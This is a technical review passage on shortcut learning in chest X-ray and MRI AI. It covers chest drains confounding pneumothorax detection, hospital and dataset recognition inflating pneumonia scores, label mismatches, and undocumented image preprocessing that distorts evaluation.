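The most direct evidence comes from Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (2022), in *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*. They ran CheXNet on about 6,250 X-rays of patients lying down at the Munich hospital. Medical students had recorded whether each image showed a pneumothorax and whether it showed a drain, and a radiology resident helped with doubtful cases. Drains appeared in 73% of the pneumothorax cases and 13% of the others, so the team could compare images with each combination of pneumothorax and drain. The table compares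 CheXNet's AUROC with that of a hypothetical model that detects only drains.

| Images with pneumothorax | Images without pneumothorax | Imaginary drain detector | CheXNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| With drain | No drain | 1.0 | 0.80–0.88 |
| No drain | With drain | 0.0 | 0.48–0.59 |
| With drain | With drain | 0.5 | – |
| No drain | No drain | 0.5 | – |

*The ranges cover three sizes of pneumothorax.*

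CheXNet had learned something about the disease, or it would have scored far lower in the second row, but the drains cancelled out nearly all the benefit. In this collection, the share of cases without drains was about the same for small and large pneumothoraces, so the low score is probably not due to untreated cases being smaller and harder to see. Even for the largest pneumothoraces, CheXNet scored only 0.55 against patients with drains.

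The same study includes 563 emergency X-rays without tubes. On these, CheXNet scored 0.72 for pneumothorax, down from its published 0.89. Radiology residents scored 0.96, and residents in other specialties scored 0.84. A change of hospital can lower any model's score, but CheXNet matched or beat its published result on five of the six other labels the team tested in these patients. The problem was therefore specific to pneumothorax, and drains are the most likely cause.

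### Other datasets and newer models

Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with CheXpert in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*. Two data science students marked chest drains until they had 300 pneumothorax images that showed a drain. The team then trained models on CheXpert and tested them on those images and 300 others with neither pneumothorax nor drains.

| Test images | AUROC, all positives with drains | AUROC, no positives with drains |
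|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

These results are for 24,000 training images. With 4,000, the gaps were only slightly wider, at 0.10 and 0.17. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) also reproduced the original result on ChestX-ray14. It used drain labels from a detector trained on another hospital's images, with reports used to identify which patients had drains.

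Further tests needed more drain labels. *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues, 2023) supplied them in a dataset called NEATX. Two team members without medical training studied guides to tubes on X-rays, then independently annotated 3,709 pneumothorax images from ChestX-ray14. Both were certain about 3,543 of them. They also marked four kinds of tube in 1,011 PadChest images. A drain detector trained on the ChestX-ray14 annotations reached an AUROC of about 0.90 against a radiologist's drain labels that the team had held back. However, NEATX has no drain annotations for ChestX-ray14 images without pneumothorax, which matters for the studies that use it.

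In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) used NEATX to test six models trained on X-rays and text together. Such a model can classify an image without further training by measuring whether the image matches more closely a phrase naming the disease or one meaning "no findings". The team trained a detector on NEATX to label drains in the images without pneumothorax.

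Five of the six models detected pneumothorax better in images with chest drains. They scored 0.09 to 0.30 higher on a measure that combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The abstract says that all six models were affected, but the results section lists CXR-CLIP as an exception. However, CXR-CLIP's AUROC for pneumothorax on MIMIC-CXR was 0.45, slightly worse than guessing.

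Models that explain their answers can make the same mistake. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) describes a case in which its model wrongly reported a pneumothorax and, when asked for evidence, cited the chest drain. The explanation made the error easy to spot.

### MedCLIP and the smaller gap

In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (August 2026) looked more closely at MedCLIP, one of Sourget and colleagues' six models. They left its image network unchanged and attached 17 simple classifiers, 16 at successive stages and one at the end. They trained these to detect pneumothorax in ChestX-ray14, and pneumothorax and enlarged hearts in PadChest. They wanted to see at which stage predictions became confident, because earlier experiments with artificial shortcuts had found that a small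 object affects the late stages and noise across the whole image affects the early ones.

On ChestX-ray14, the final classifier had an AUROC of 0.840 for images with drains and 0.812 for images without, a gap of only 0.028. It was also poorly calibrated, meaning its predicted probabilities did not match how often the disease was present. It was overconfident in both groups, slightly less so for images with drains.

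Confidence in the pneumothorax cases rose sharply from the thirteenth stage, which Pedersen and colleagues interpret as a sign of the drain shortcut. This is weak evidence because confidence also rose for cases without drains, and the edge of a collapsed lung is also a small feature that a network might recognise late.

The team then looked at five images that the automatic detector had labelled "no drain". Three of them showed a small drain near the top corner. Five images are too few to estimate an error rate, but the overall drain rates also raise doubts about the detector. It found drains in 46% of the test images without pneumothorax, while Rudolph and colleagues found them in 13% of theirs. Differences between the hospitals may explain some of this gap, but the detector was trained only on images with pneumothorax and may have mistaken other tubes for drains.

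The choice of negative images is a likely reason for the small gap. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues compared every group with images that had no drains, so recognising a drain helped with the treated cases. Pedersen and colleagues also counted negative images with and without drains separately. If they divided their scores the same way, they compared treated cases with other patients who had drains, and untreated cases with patients who had none. The imaginary drain detector in the table above would then score 0.5 on both comparisons and show no gap. A model could therefore rely heavily on drains and still show a small gap under this design.

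Wrong drain labels also shrink the gap, because they mix the two groups. The MedCLIP classifiers had been trained on ChestX-ray14, while Sourget and colleagues tested the model without such training and used a different measure. Because so much differs between the studies, we cannot tell from them whether one model depends on drains more than another. Finding out would require reliable drain labels for images with and without pneumothorax, and a test of all four combinations of drain and pneumothorax.

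### Remedies and their costs

NEATX shows that people without medical training can mark chest drains fairly well, so radiologists need not do it. Cheplygina and colleagues recommend such annotations for training but warn against using them to claim that one algorithm is better than another. Getting labels from written reports takes less effort, but the reports often omit devices.

A more thorough approach is to label many findings at once. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) tested a commercial model trained on 124 findings, including drains. Its AUROC for ordinary pneumothorax was 0.981 overall and 0.986 in cases without drains. The shortcut is avoidable, though the developer paid for the study, the test images came from the same population as the training images, and only 65 of the ordinary pneumothoraces had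 no drain.

Rueckel and colleagues had radiologists check outlines of the pneumothorax on all 3,993 positive training images. Outlines show where the pneumothorax is, so training on them can also reduce a model's reliance on shortcuts that nobody has noticed. The AUROC was 0.89 with drains and 0.83 without, compared with 0.77 and 0.60 for an earlier version that had outlines on only about half of its positive images. The new version also had training images from more hospitals, so the outlines may not account for all of the improvement.

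Drain labels can also correct a model after training. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained a model on data in which 75% of pneumothorax cases had drains and 75% of the others did not. It scored 0.995 when every test image followed that pattern and 0.23 when every image broke it. They then adjusted its predictions separately for patients with and without drains, to remove the assumption that a drain makes disease more likely. After the adjustment, it scored 0.73 in both tests. This method requires a person or another model to determine whether each new patient has a drain.

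A model built to ignore chest drains may perform poorly on patients who have them. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026) had an AI coding agent build such a model to a clinician's instructions. Its AUROC on images without drains improved in every group of patients tested. But at the chosen threshold, it detected 68% of pneumothoraces in images without drains and 55% in patients with drains. According to its user guide, the model is not validated for patients with drains.

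Testing the model on subgroups takes the least work of the remedies because only the test images need drain labels, but it does not repair the model. Untreated cases are also scarce (Graf and colleagues had 39 images), so the results can be imprecise. Testers also need to know which groups to test. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried to find them automatically by clustering positive images according to the model's internal features. In ChestX-ray14, 84% of the images in the cluster with few errors had drains, against 17% in the cluster with many. The same method failed to separate the known subgroups in the MURA arm X-rays.

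*Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* excluded treated cases and reports AUROCs above 0.94. Excluding images with drains prevents a model from using the drain as a shortcut, but it also removes most of the pneumothorax images. ChestX-ray14 has 5,302 of these. If 80% have drains, about 1,060 remain, and if only 60% of those labels are right, about 640 show the disease. The exclusion must also cover images without pneumothorax, or a model could learn that a drain means a healthy lung. Because the resulting model would not be trained on patients with drains, a hospital could not rely on it to check whether a treated lung had collapsed again.

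## Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

If pneumonia is much more common at one hospital than at another, a model can use the hospital as a shortcut, much as it can use a chest drain. The concern largely goes back to *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), who knew of no earlier study that had tested whether deep learning models for radiology work outside the hospitals that supplied their training images.

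### Three hospital systems

The team used the NIH images, a private collection from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the small public collection from Indiana.

| | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal X-rays | 112,120 | 42,396 | 3,807 |
| Patients | 30,805 | 12,904 | 3,683 |
| Mean age | 47 | 63 | 50 |
| Images labelled pneumonia | 1.2% | 34.2% | 1.0% |
| Who or what labelled the reports | Rule-based software | Software trained on 405 hand-labelled reports | Human curators |

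Pneumonia was about 30 times as common at Mount Sinai as at the NIH or Indiana. Part of the difference is real, since most of Mount Sinai's images were portable scans of inpatients too ill to go to the radiology department, and Indiana's patients were all outpatients. Some of it probably comes from the labels, because Mount Sinai's software marked pneumonia as present when a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, while the NIH software discarded such mentions.

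Zech and colleagues trained the same type of network as CheXNet on images from the NIH, from Mount Sinai, and from both together. They then tested each version on images from new patients.

| Training images | Test: NIH | Test: Mount Sinai | Test: Indiana | Test: NIH and Mount Sinai pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.773 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 | 0.862 |
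| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.931 |
| None (pneumonia rate of the hospital only) | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 0.861 |

*All figures are AUROCs. The last row is a rule that ignores the X-ray and ranks each image by its hospital's pneumonia rate.*

The model trained on data from both hospitals had by far the highest AUROC, 0.931, but only on the pooled test. Within each hospital, it did about as well as the model trained on that hospital alone. The rule that used no X-rays scored 0.861 on the pooled test.

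At a threshold that detected 95% of pneumonia cases, the model trained on both hospitals had a specificity of 71% on the pooled images. At thresholds set separately to detect 95% of cases at each hospital, its specificity was 23% at NIH and 45% at Mount Sinai.

The models trained on one hospital did worse at the other. The Mount Sinai model scored 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.717 at NIH, a drop of 0.085. NIH's own model reached only 0.750 at NIH, so the test there was harder, and training elsewhere accounts for only 0.033 of the drop. The gap between the outside and local models was larger at Mount Sinai, where the NIH model scored 0.107 below the local one.

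### How the hospital alone produces a good score

Suppose hospitals A and B contribute 1,000 images each, with pneumonia in 34% of A's and 1% of B's. A model gives one score to every image from A and a lower score to every image from B. To calculate the AUROC, each image that shows pneumonia is paired with each image that does not. The AUROC is the fraction of pairs in which the pneumonia image has the higher score, with ties counting as half.

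| Image with pneumonia | Image without pneumonia | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (340) | B (990) | 336,600 | Right |
| A (340) | A (660) | 224,400 | Tie |
| B (10) | B (990) | 9,900 | Tie |
| B (10) | A (660) | 6,600 | Wrong |

AUROC = (336,600 + ½ × 234,300) ÷ 577,500 = 0.79

The model gives all patients at the same hospital the same score, so within each hospital its AUROC is 0.5 and it cannot distinguish patients with pneumonia from those without it. Yet its pooled AUROC is higher than the 0.750 that the real NIH model achieved on NIH patients. The hospital was an even stronger predictor of pneumonia in Zech and colleagues' data, because NIH supplied nearly three quarters of the test images and almost none of them showed pneumonia.

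The same arithmetic can account for the 0.931. Going by the paper's accuracy figures, about 73.7% of the pairs in the pooled test match a Mount Sinai pneumonia image with an NIH image without pneumonia. Another 18.2% are within Mount Sinai and 6.5% within NIH, and the remaining 1.6% match an NIH pneumonia image with a Mount Sinai image without pneumonia. If the model ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, and otherwise performed as it did within each hospital, its score would be

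0.737 × 1 + 0.182 × 0.805 + 0.065 × 0.733 + 0.016 × 0 = 0.93

This does not prove that the model worked that way. Some cross-hospital pairs may have been easy for medical reasons, such as a very ill inpatient paired with a healthy outpatient. But recognising the hospital would be enough to explain the whole improvement.

### Recognising the hospital and the ward

Zech and colleagues then trained a network to name the hospital each image came from. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and 737 of 771 from Indiana. One strong clue was the metal marker that technicians place in a corner of the image to show left or right. Covering the markers would not have hidden the source, because when the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

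A second network identified which Mount Sinai department a portable X-ray came from. It classified all 5,805 inpatient scans and all 449 emergency scans correctly. The team learned why only after looking through the images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency images with black and white reversed and with distinctive text. Pneumonia was more common among inpatients (41%) than emergency patients (33%). A model built for a single hospital can therefore have the same problem.

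This case supports the claim about unreviewed release less than the emphysema labels or the chest drains did. A reviewer who opened a few dozen images would notice reversed greys, but no review of the NIH images alone could have found confounding between hospitals, which only arises when someone merges their data. Dataset creators can record the scanner and ward for each image so that users can check whether disease rates vary with them. NIH did not even report how many of its images came from inpatients.

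### Varying the pneumonia rate

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the inflated scores, Zech and colleagues drew five samples of 10,000 patients from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5%, and only the share of cases from each hospital changed.

| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUROC from the hospital alone | Model, pooled test | Model, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
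| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

*The third column applies the calculation for hospitals A and B to each pair of rates.*

When pneumonia rates were equal across the pooled hospitals, the model did about as well at Indiana as on the pooled test. As the difference between the rates grew, whichever hospital had the higher rate, the pooled score rose and the Indiana score fell. Since little else changed, the unequal rates must have caused the rise in the pooled score.

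The fall at Indiana is less certain. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images, which gives each score a margin of error of about 0.09, and the paper does not test the five Indiana scores against each other. The full pooled model, trained on far more images with very unequal pneumonia rates, also had the highest Indiana score, 0.815. The study clearly shows that pooling made the model look better than it was, but it is harder to tell from these data whether pooling also made the model worse.

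### Telling the four large datasets apart

Networks can tell public datasets apart as easily as they can the hospitals in Zech and colleagues' study. Rafferty and Rajan trained a network to identify whether an image came from MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 or PadChest. It correctly identified at least 99.9% of the images from three of the datasets and 90% of those from CheXpert. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

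Many of these images have text printed on them, which makes the task easy. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, tried to remove such clues. They saved all images in the same format and size, cropped them to the lungs and covered the top corners with black patches. Their best network still had an accuracy of 99.3%. It reached 99.0% when they left only the heart and lung area visible, and 88.6% when they reduced each image to thin white outlines of the organs. The outlines may reflect differences in age, build or posture between the patient groups. They may also reflect errors by the software that drew them, if those errors differed between datasets.

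In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) cropped images to the central 8 by 8 pixels. A network still identified the right dataset 73% of the time, and distinguished MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert from ChestX-ray14 and PadChest with 99.6% accuracy. The first two datasets come as JPEG files and the others as PNG files, so file conversion is a likely source of the signal.

Recognition is less accurate when there are more hospitals to tell apart. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) used a simple classifier to identify where an X-ray came from, based on the internal features of general-purpose medical models. The classifier identified the correct scanner manufacturer, out of 15, for 86% of images and the correct institution, out of 37, for 47%.

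None of these tests shows that a disease model uses the information. Compton and colleagues come closer by examining networks trained to detect disease. The networks' internal features separated the hospitals almost perfectly, including hospitals absent from the training data. But a model trained only on images from one hospital can only learn shortcuts that vary within it, such as the ward or the scanner, so it would not learn to use the hospital itself as a clue.

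### Seven architectures on four datasets

This matters for Rafferty and Rajan's main experiment, in which they trained each model on a single dataset. They tested seven types of network on six labels: no finding, pneumonia, pneumothorax, enlarged heart, pleural effusion and lung cancer. The table shows the lowest and highest average AUROC among the seven.

| Training data | Test: CheXpert | Test: MIMIC-CXR | Test: ChestX-ray14 | Test: PadChest |
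|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.74–0.85 | 0.56–0.70 | 0.48–0.61 | 0.54–0.88 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.50–0.58 | 0.76–0.89 | 0.48–0.74 | 0.49–0.86 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.48–0.54 | 0.51–0.69 | 0.87–0.92 | 0.72–0.90 |
| PadChest | 0.53–0.65 | 0.48–0.68 | 0.81–0.83 | 0.92–0.94 |

Many of the external results are barely better than guessing. Rafferty and Rajan attribute them to differences between the datasets, but the results are so low that the experiment's set-up probably contributed.

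The result for transfer from MIMIC-CXR to CheXpert is the hardest to believe. Both datasets use the same labelling software and list of labels, and the team used only one type of frontal view from each, yet five of the seven networks scored between 0.49 and 0.52. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, also trained a model on MIMIC-CXR, and it scored 0.85 on that dataset, 0.73 on CheXpert and 0.76 on the NIH images. Only two of their five findings were among Rafferty and Rajan's six, so the averages are not strictly comparable. Still, a model that had learned to detect large pleural effusions in Boston should detect some of them at Stanford. *CheXpedition* (2020) also casts doubt on the result, since its leading CheXpert models matched or exceeded the average radiologist on an external dataset.

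The results also vary widely between similar networks. When trained on MIMIC-CXR, ResNet101 scored 0.86 on PadChest, while the closely related ResNeXt101 scored 0.49. This is hard to reconcile with Rafferty and Rajan's conclusion that the pair of datasets matters more than the choice of network. They ran each combination with only one random seed, so chance differences in training may explain some of the variation.

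Case selection is another weakness. To even out the labels, the team removed redundant and borderline images with common labels before separating training from test images. This probably made the tests easier, which would inflate the internal scores. The removal also left only 48 pneumothorax images in PadChest. A 10% test split would contain about five, and those five would determine a sixth of the average score.

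### Thresholds carried over from one dataset to another

Rafferty and Rajan also chose a threshold for each label on the home dataset and kept it unchanged elsewhere. Most models then flagged nearly everyone. One trained on ChestX-ray14 had a sensitivity of 99.9% and a specificity of 0.1% on MIMIC-CXR. (The text of the paper swaps the two figures, but its table and the F1 score of 0.286 fit this order.)

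A model can rank patients well but classify them badly because its thresholds do not suit the new data. ConvNeXt-B, another network trained on ChestX-ray14, had an AUROC of 0.87 on PadChest, but at the old thresholds its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity 0.1%. Choosing new thresholds on some local images would probably have fixed much of this, although Rafferty and Rajan argue that hospitals can rarely do so in practice.

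These figures are averages over all six labels, so the model must have marked almost every image as positive for pneumothorax, pneumonia and also "no finding". A different mix of patients is unlikely to cause that. One possible cause is a mismatch in how the software scaled pixel values, which could also explain some of the near-chance AUROCs.

### Differences in what the labels mean

Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) argue in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* that differences between labels matter more than differences between images. They began with a puzzling result from a model trained on the NIH data.

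| Finding | AUROC on NIH images | AUROC on PadChest images | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.73 | 0.83 | +0.10 |
| Consolidation | 0.82 | 0.91 | +0.09 |
| Mass | 0.88 | 0.89 | +0.01 |
| Nodule | 0.81 | 0.74 | −0.07 |
| Infiltration | 0.73 | 0.60 | −0.13 |

On the Spanish X-rays, the model did better on pneumonia and consolidation, and much worse on the loosely defined infiltration. If the images had looked too different for the model, it should have done worse on most findings. Cohen and colleagues also compared the labels that different groups had given to the same NIH images, and found poor agreement, which the images cannot have caused. Their paper also describes models that perform well but make different predictions.

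The argument does not rule out image differences. A shortcut can affect one finding without affecting others, as chest drains do with pneumothorax. The pneumonia score may also be higher on PadChest because its cases were easier to separate, for example if NIH's patients had more advanced lung disease. The results do show that an external score for a vaguely defined finding depends on the labels as well as the model.

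Differences in label meaning explain only part of the problem in Rafferty and Rajan's study. They excluded infiltration, but they combined "mass" and "nodule" into lung cancer for two datasets and used "lung lesion" for the other two. This difference can lower the scores for one label in six, but it cannot explain the failure between MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, where the definitions match.

Ong Ly and colleagues estimated roughly how much image signals contribute by randomly shuffling the pixels of every X-ray, which destroys the anatomy and leaves only the mix of light and dark. Models trained on shuffled images still reached an AUROC of 0.63 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.57 on CheXpert, but only 0.45 to 0.51 on shuffled images from elsewhere. This suggests that they weren't relying on the whitening some diseases cause, since that should help at any hospital.

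These signals can raise a model's score by up to 0.13 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.07 on CheXpert. Training elsewhere lowered scores by similar amounts in the same study. The CheXpert model scored 0.08 below the local model on MIMIC-CXR, and the MIMIC-CXR model scored 0.06 below the local model on CheXpert. A loss of that size between large American hospitals is plausible, and scanner or ward signals could account for much of it. Most of the additional loss in Rafferty and Rajan's results probably comes from their set-up.

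In tests by Cohen and colleagues, training on a hospital's own data worked better than using larger datasets from elsewhere, but they are sceptical of the approach because they suspect that such models adapt to the habits of the local labellers. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026), which describes a system for hospitals in Thailand, is more positive, and cites the team's earlier finding that local adaptation closed much of the gap. Both can be right, because a model that learns local labelling habits will score better against local labels. Only a test set read by independent radiologists can show whether it also detects more disease.

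### Pooling more hospitals

Training on images from a second hospital can make a model less accurate for some groups of patients, although it is often suggested as a way to show the model more scanners and more kinds of patients. Compton and colleagues tested this under favourable conditions, because the hospital they added was always one they also tested on. They divided the test images into four groups, with and without the disease at each of two hospitals, and recorded the accuracy in the group where the model did worst. Adding the second hospital lowered that accuracy in 47 of 108 cases, or 43%.

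In 37 of those 47, accuracy rose for the images that a hospital shortcut would get right and fell for the others. Adding data also tended to harm performance more when the disease was rarer at the added hospital. Among the large datasets, 9.3% of CheXpert's frontal images have a pneumothorax label, compared with 0.3% of PadChest's, so merging them would recreate the difference in prevalence between Mount Sinai and NIH.

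Accuracy in the worst group also depends on the threshold. Adding a hospital with little disease can make a model flag fewer patients everywhere, even if it has not learned to recognise the hospital. This may explain part of the effect, but it does not so easily explain the 37 cases that match the shortcut.

Compton and colleagues then discarded images without the disease until it was equally common in both hospitals' data. This improved results in 45 of the 47 cases where simple pooling had hurt, but only 33 of them ended up better than training on one hospital's data. It worsened results in 26 of the 61 cases where simple pooling had helped, probably because it discarded useful images. Adding a second hospital's data nearly always helped models detect enlarged hearts but rarely helped them detect pneumonia. Compton and colleagues suggest that a model relies more on recognising the hospital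 when the disease is hard to see.

Ong Ly and colleagues also got mixed results from pooling datasets. Adding the NIH images to MIMIC-CXR lowered the AUROC on CheXpert from 0.73 to 0.69. Adding CheXpert to MIMIC-CXR raised the AUROC on the NIH images from 0.76 to 0.77.

A model can learn from several hospitals without linking the hospital to the disease if it first trains without labels. In *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), a network learned general features from unlabelled images from two sites, and a simple pneumonia classifier then learned from the labels of one. The AUROC on a third site rose by about 0.095. But the three sites were NIH, CheXpert and RSNA, and the RSNA images are relabelled NIH images, so the third site was not always new. Making the hospital harder to recognise did not reliably improve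 the results.

Pooling is therefore most useful when disease rates and labelling rules are similar across hospitals, or when the finding is easy to see. It fails when a model can predict the label from the hospital. Balancing disease rates across hospitals can help, but not if all the positive images come from one source, as in many merged COVID-19 datasets.

### Testing at another hospital

An external test with enough positive cases can expose a shortcut that exists only at the training hospital, as it did when the Mount Sinai and NIH models were each tested on the other's images. The Mount Sinai model's AUROC fell from 0.802 to 0.756 at Indiana, but with only 39 pneumonia images there, the true figure could have been anywhere from 0.67 to 0.84.

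Merging the test sets can hide the problem even if the model was trained on images from only one hospital. The Mount Sinai model scored 0.802 on its own hospital's patients and 0.717 on NIH's, but 0.862 on the two together. Its training data included no NIH images. It presumably gave Mount Sinai's images higher pneumonia scores on average, and in the merged test ranking them above NIH's was usually correct. Researchers who test at several hospitals need to report a separate result for each.

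Some shortcuts also work at the new hospital. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays had passed through the body from front to back or back to front, on external images as well as internal ones. If either is linked to the disease at both hospitals, a model can use it and still pass the external test. Zech and colleagues give the example of portable scanners, which hospitals use for their sickest patients. A pneumonia model that relied on signs of a portable scan could do well at many hospitals but would be little help in deciding which patients on a ward had pneumonia. To detect this, testers would have to compare patients on the same ward who had the same kind of scan, so they need the ward and type of scan recorded for every image.

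## Image processing done before release and left undocumented

The header of a clinical DICOM file has fields for the scanner, the view and the display settings. The JPEG and PNG files in public datasets have no such header. Their pixels also differ from those in the clinical file, because the team behind each dataset processed the images before release, and users cannot always find out how.

### From a clinical file to a public image

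A chest X-ray in DICOM format commonly has 4,096 levels of grey or more, while an ordinary JPEG has 256. A team that converts one to the other does some or all of the following:

1. It corrects reversed images, since some scanners store black as white and white as black.
2. It applies a window. This means choosing a range of pixel values, spreading that range over the available greys, and turning everything below it black and everything above it white. A radiologist can move the window while reading, but a saved JPEG fixes it.
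3. It equalises the contrast, so that each grey occurs about equally often. A pixel's new grey then depends on its rank among all the pixels in the image, and the same tissue can come out lighter in one patient than in another.
4. It crops or shrinks the image.
5. It compresses the file.
6. It drops the header, perhaps after copying a few fields into a spreadsheet.

Suppose the original greys in an image run from 0 (black) to 4,095 (white), and a team reduces them to 256 levels. Converting the whole range merges every 16 original levels into one, while applying a window from 1,000 to 2,023 merges every four levels inside the window into one.

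| | Original values | Whole range squeezed | Window 1,000–2,023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung, and a faint nodule in it | 1,200 and 1,210 | 75 and 75 | 50 and 52 |
| Heart, and a mass behind it | 2,100 and 2,200 | 131 and 137 | 255 and 255 |

Compressing the full range of pixel values into fewer grey levels can erase a faint nodule, and clipping values outside a narrower window can erase a mass. In real images, noise scatters neighbouring pixels over several levels, so a faint nodule may survive as a slight difference in average brightness if it is large enough. Noise does not preserve a mass if the values in and around it all lie well above the window, because clipping sets them to the same level. Such clipping may partly explain why Oakden-Rayner could often see nothing behind the heart in ChestX-ray14.

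Shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels. Going from 3,000 by 2,000 pixels to 1,024 by 1,024 merges nearly six original pixels into each new one. A line one pixel wide and 40 levels brighter than its surroundings ends up 14 to 20 levels brighter, depending on its direction. At 224 by 224, a common input size for neural networks, the line is only 3 to 5 levels brighter, which is less than one step on a scale of 256. Researchers who work at that size would lose the line anyway, so a reduced release mainly limits those who want to work at higher resolution. Rafferty and Rajan cite evidence that higher resolution helps models detect subtle disease.

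### What the four teams did

| Dataset | Greys and contrast | Size | Record of the conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | Default window from each file's header | 1,024 × 1,024 | Two sentences in the paper |
| CheXpert | 256 levels | Original, or about 390 × 320 in the small version | Brief description; software not public as of 2021 |
| MIMIC-CXR-JPG | Lowest to highest value squeezed into 256 levels, then equalised | Original | Step-by-step description, public code and the DICOM originals |
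| PadChest | Window from the header, when available | Original | Description in the paper; a file with 33 fields for each study |

Wang and colleagues write that resizing the NIH images did not significantly reduce their detail, but they cite no test of this in their two sentences on processing. They also do not explain how they made rectangular X-rays square. Stretching an X-ray would distort the shape of a nodule, and cropping it could cut off the edge of a lung.

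Garbin and colleagues report that the CheXpert images were reduced to 256 grey levels and made smaller, but they do not describe the window or any change in contrast. They also say that information about which device took each image is not available. Anyone running a CheXpert model on a local hospital's images therefore has to guess how to prepare them.

The MIMIC-CXR-JPG description is by far the most complete, but it contains mistakes. Johnson and colleagues refer to 12-bit JPEGs (4,096 grey levels) in their introduction and 8-bit JPEGs (256 grey levels) in their method. They also write that they inverted images where necessary so that air appears white and the area outside the body black. This can't be right, because the area outside the body is also air, and both are dark in a normal chest X-ray. Readers can check the processing by looking at the code or converting the originals again.

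As described, the team reduced each image to 256 levels before equalising the contrast, so equalisation could not recover a difference that the reduction had already erased, such as the nodule in the example. The reduction also depends on the most extreme pixels, so one very bright patch, such as a metal marker, can leave fewer levels for the lungs.

Processing rules can also affect which patients are in a dataset. Bustos and colleagues initially excluded files in MONOCHROME1, the DICOM format in which low values mean white. If one ward's scanner saves all its images that way, the rule removes every image from that ward. Such a rule could have removed all the portable emergency scans at Mount Sinai, where the system stored them with black and white reversed.

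Rafferty and Rajan write that most public datasets do not document their acquisition settings or preprocessing decisions. Among these four datasets, that criticism is too harsh on MIMIC-CXR and about right for CheXpert. The tests on pneumonia models showed that differences in processing help networks tell the datasets apart, and these differences may explain part of the poor results on external images. But those experiments changed the hospital, the patients and the labels along with the processing, so they cannot isolate its effect.

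### Hidden processing in MRI research

*Implicit data crimes* (Shimron, Tamir and colleagues, 2022) reports a controlled experiment on how much preprocessing can inflate a method's apparent performance in magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). The study began with a failed replication. Michael Lustig, who led it, told the Cockrell School of Engineering at the University of Texas that his team worked for several months before realising that the images behind another group's promising results had been preprocessed.

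An MRI scanner measures many wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and a computer adds them up into an image. Measuring only some of the patterns makes the scan faster, but reconstruction software then has to fill in the rest. To test this software, researchers take a complete set of measurements, delete most of it and compare the reconstruction with the full image. Raw measurements are scarce, so many researchers download finished images and calculate artificial measurements from them.

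Scanners often enlarge an image by adding zeros around the measured data. In the artificial measurements, the genuine data then occupy only the centre. Tests usually keep more of the centre than of the edges, so they keep more genuine data than the researchers intend. In one simulation, the test nominally kept 17% of the data, which would make a scan six times faster. After the scanner's default enlargement, it kept 24% or 38% of the genuine data, depending on how heavily it sampled the centre, so the true speed-up was 4.1 or 2.6 times.

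Shimron and colleagues then took raw knee scans and processed them in known ways. They tuned, trained and tested three kinds of reconstruction software separately on each version. The table shows how far the measured error fell compared with unprocessed data.

| Processing | Compressed sensing | Dictionary learning | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros added (default enlargement) | 26–34% | 37–42% | 38–41% |
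| Heavy JPEG compression | 39–67% | 15–36% | 36–44% |

*The ranges cover different sampling patterns in the first row and different scan speeds in the second. The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 48%, but its results include the 67%.*

JPEG compression lowered the measured error while making the images visibly worse, because the test compared each reconstruction with an image that had lost the same detail. Even at the default compression setting, the error in one example was 30% lower, although the pictures looked alike.

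The reverse test is closer to what would happen in a hospital. When the team trained a network on enlarged data and applied it to data without the added zeros, its performance dropped by 47%, and some fine detail in the knee cartilage was barely visible. The test images came from only seven people, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere, but the effect was in the same direction for all three methods.

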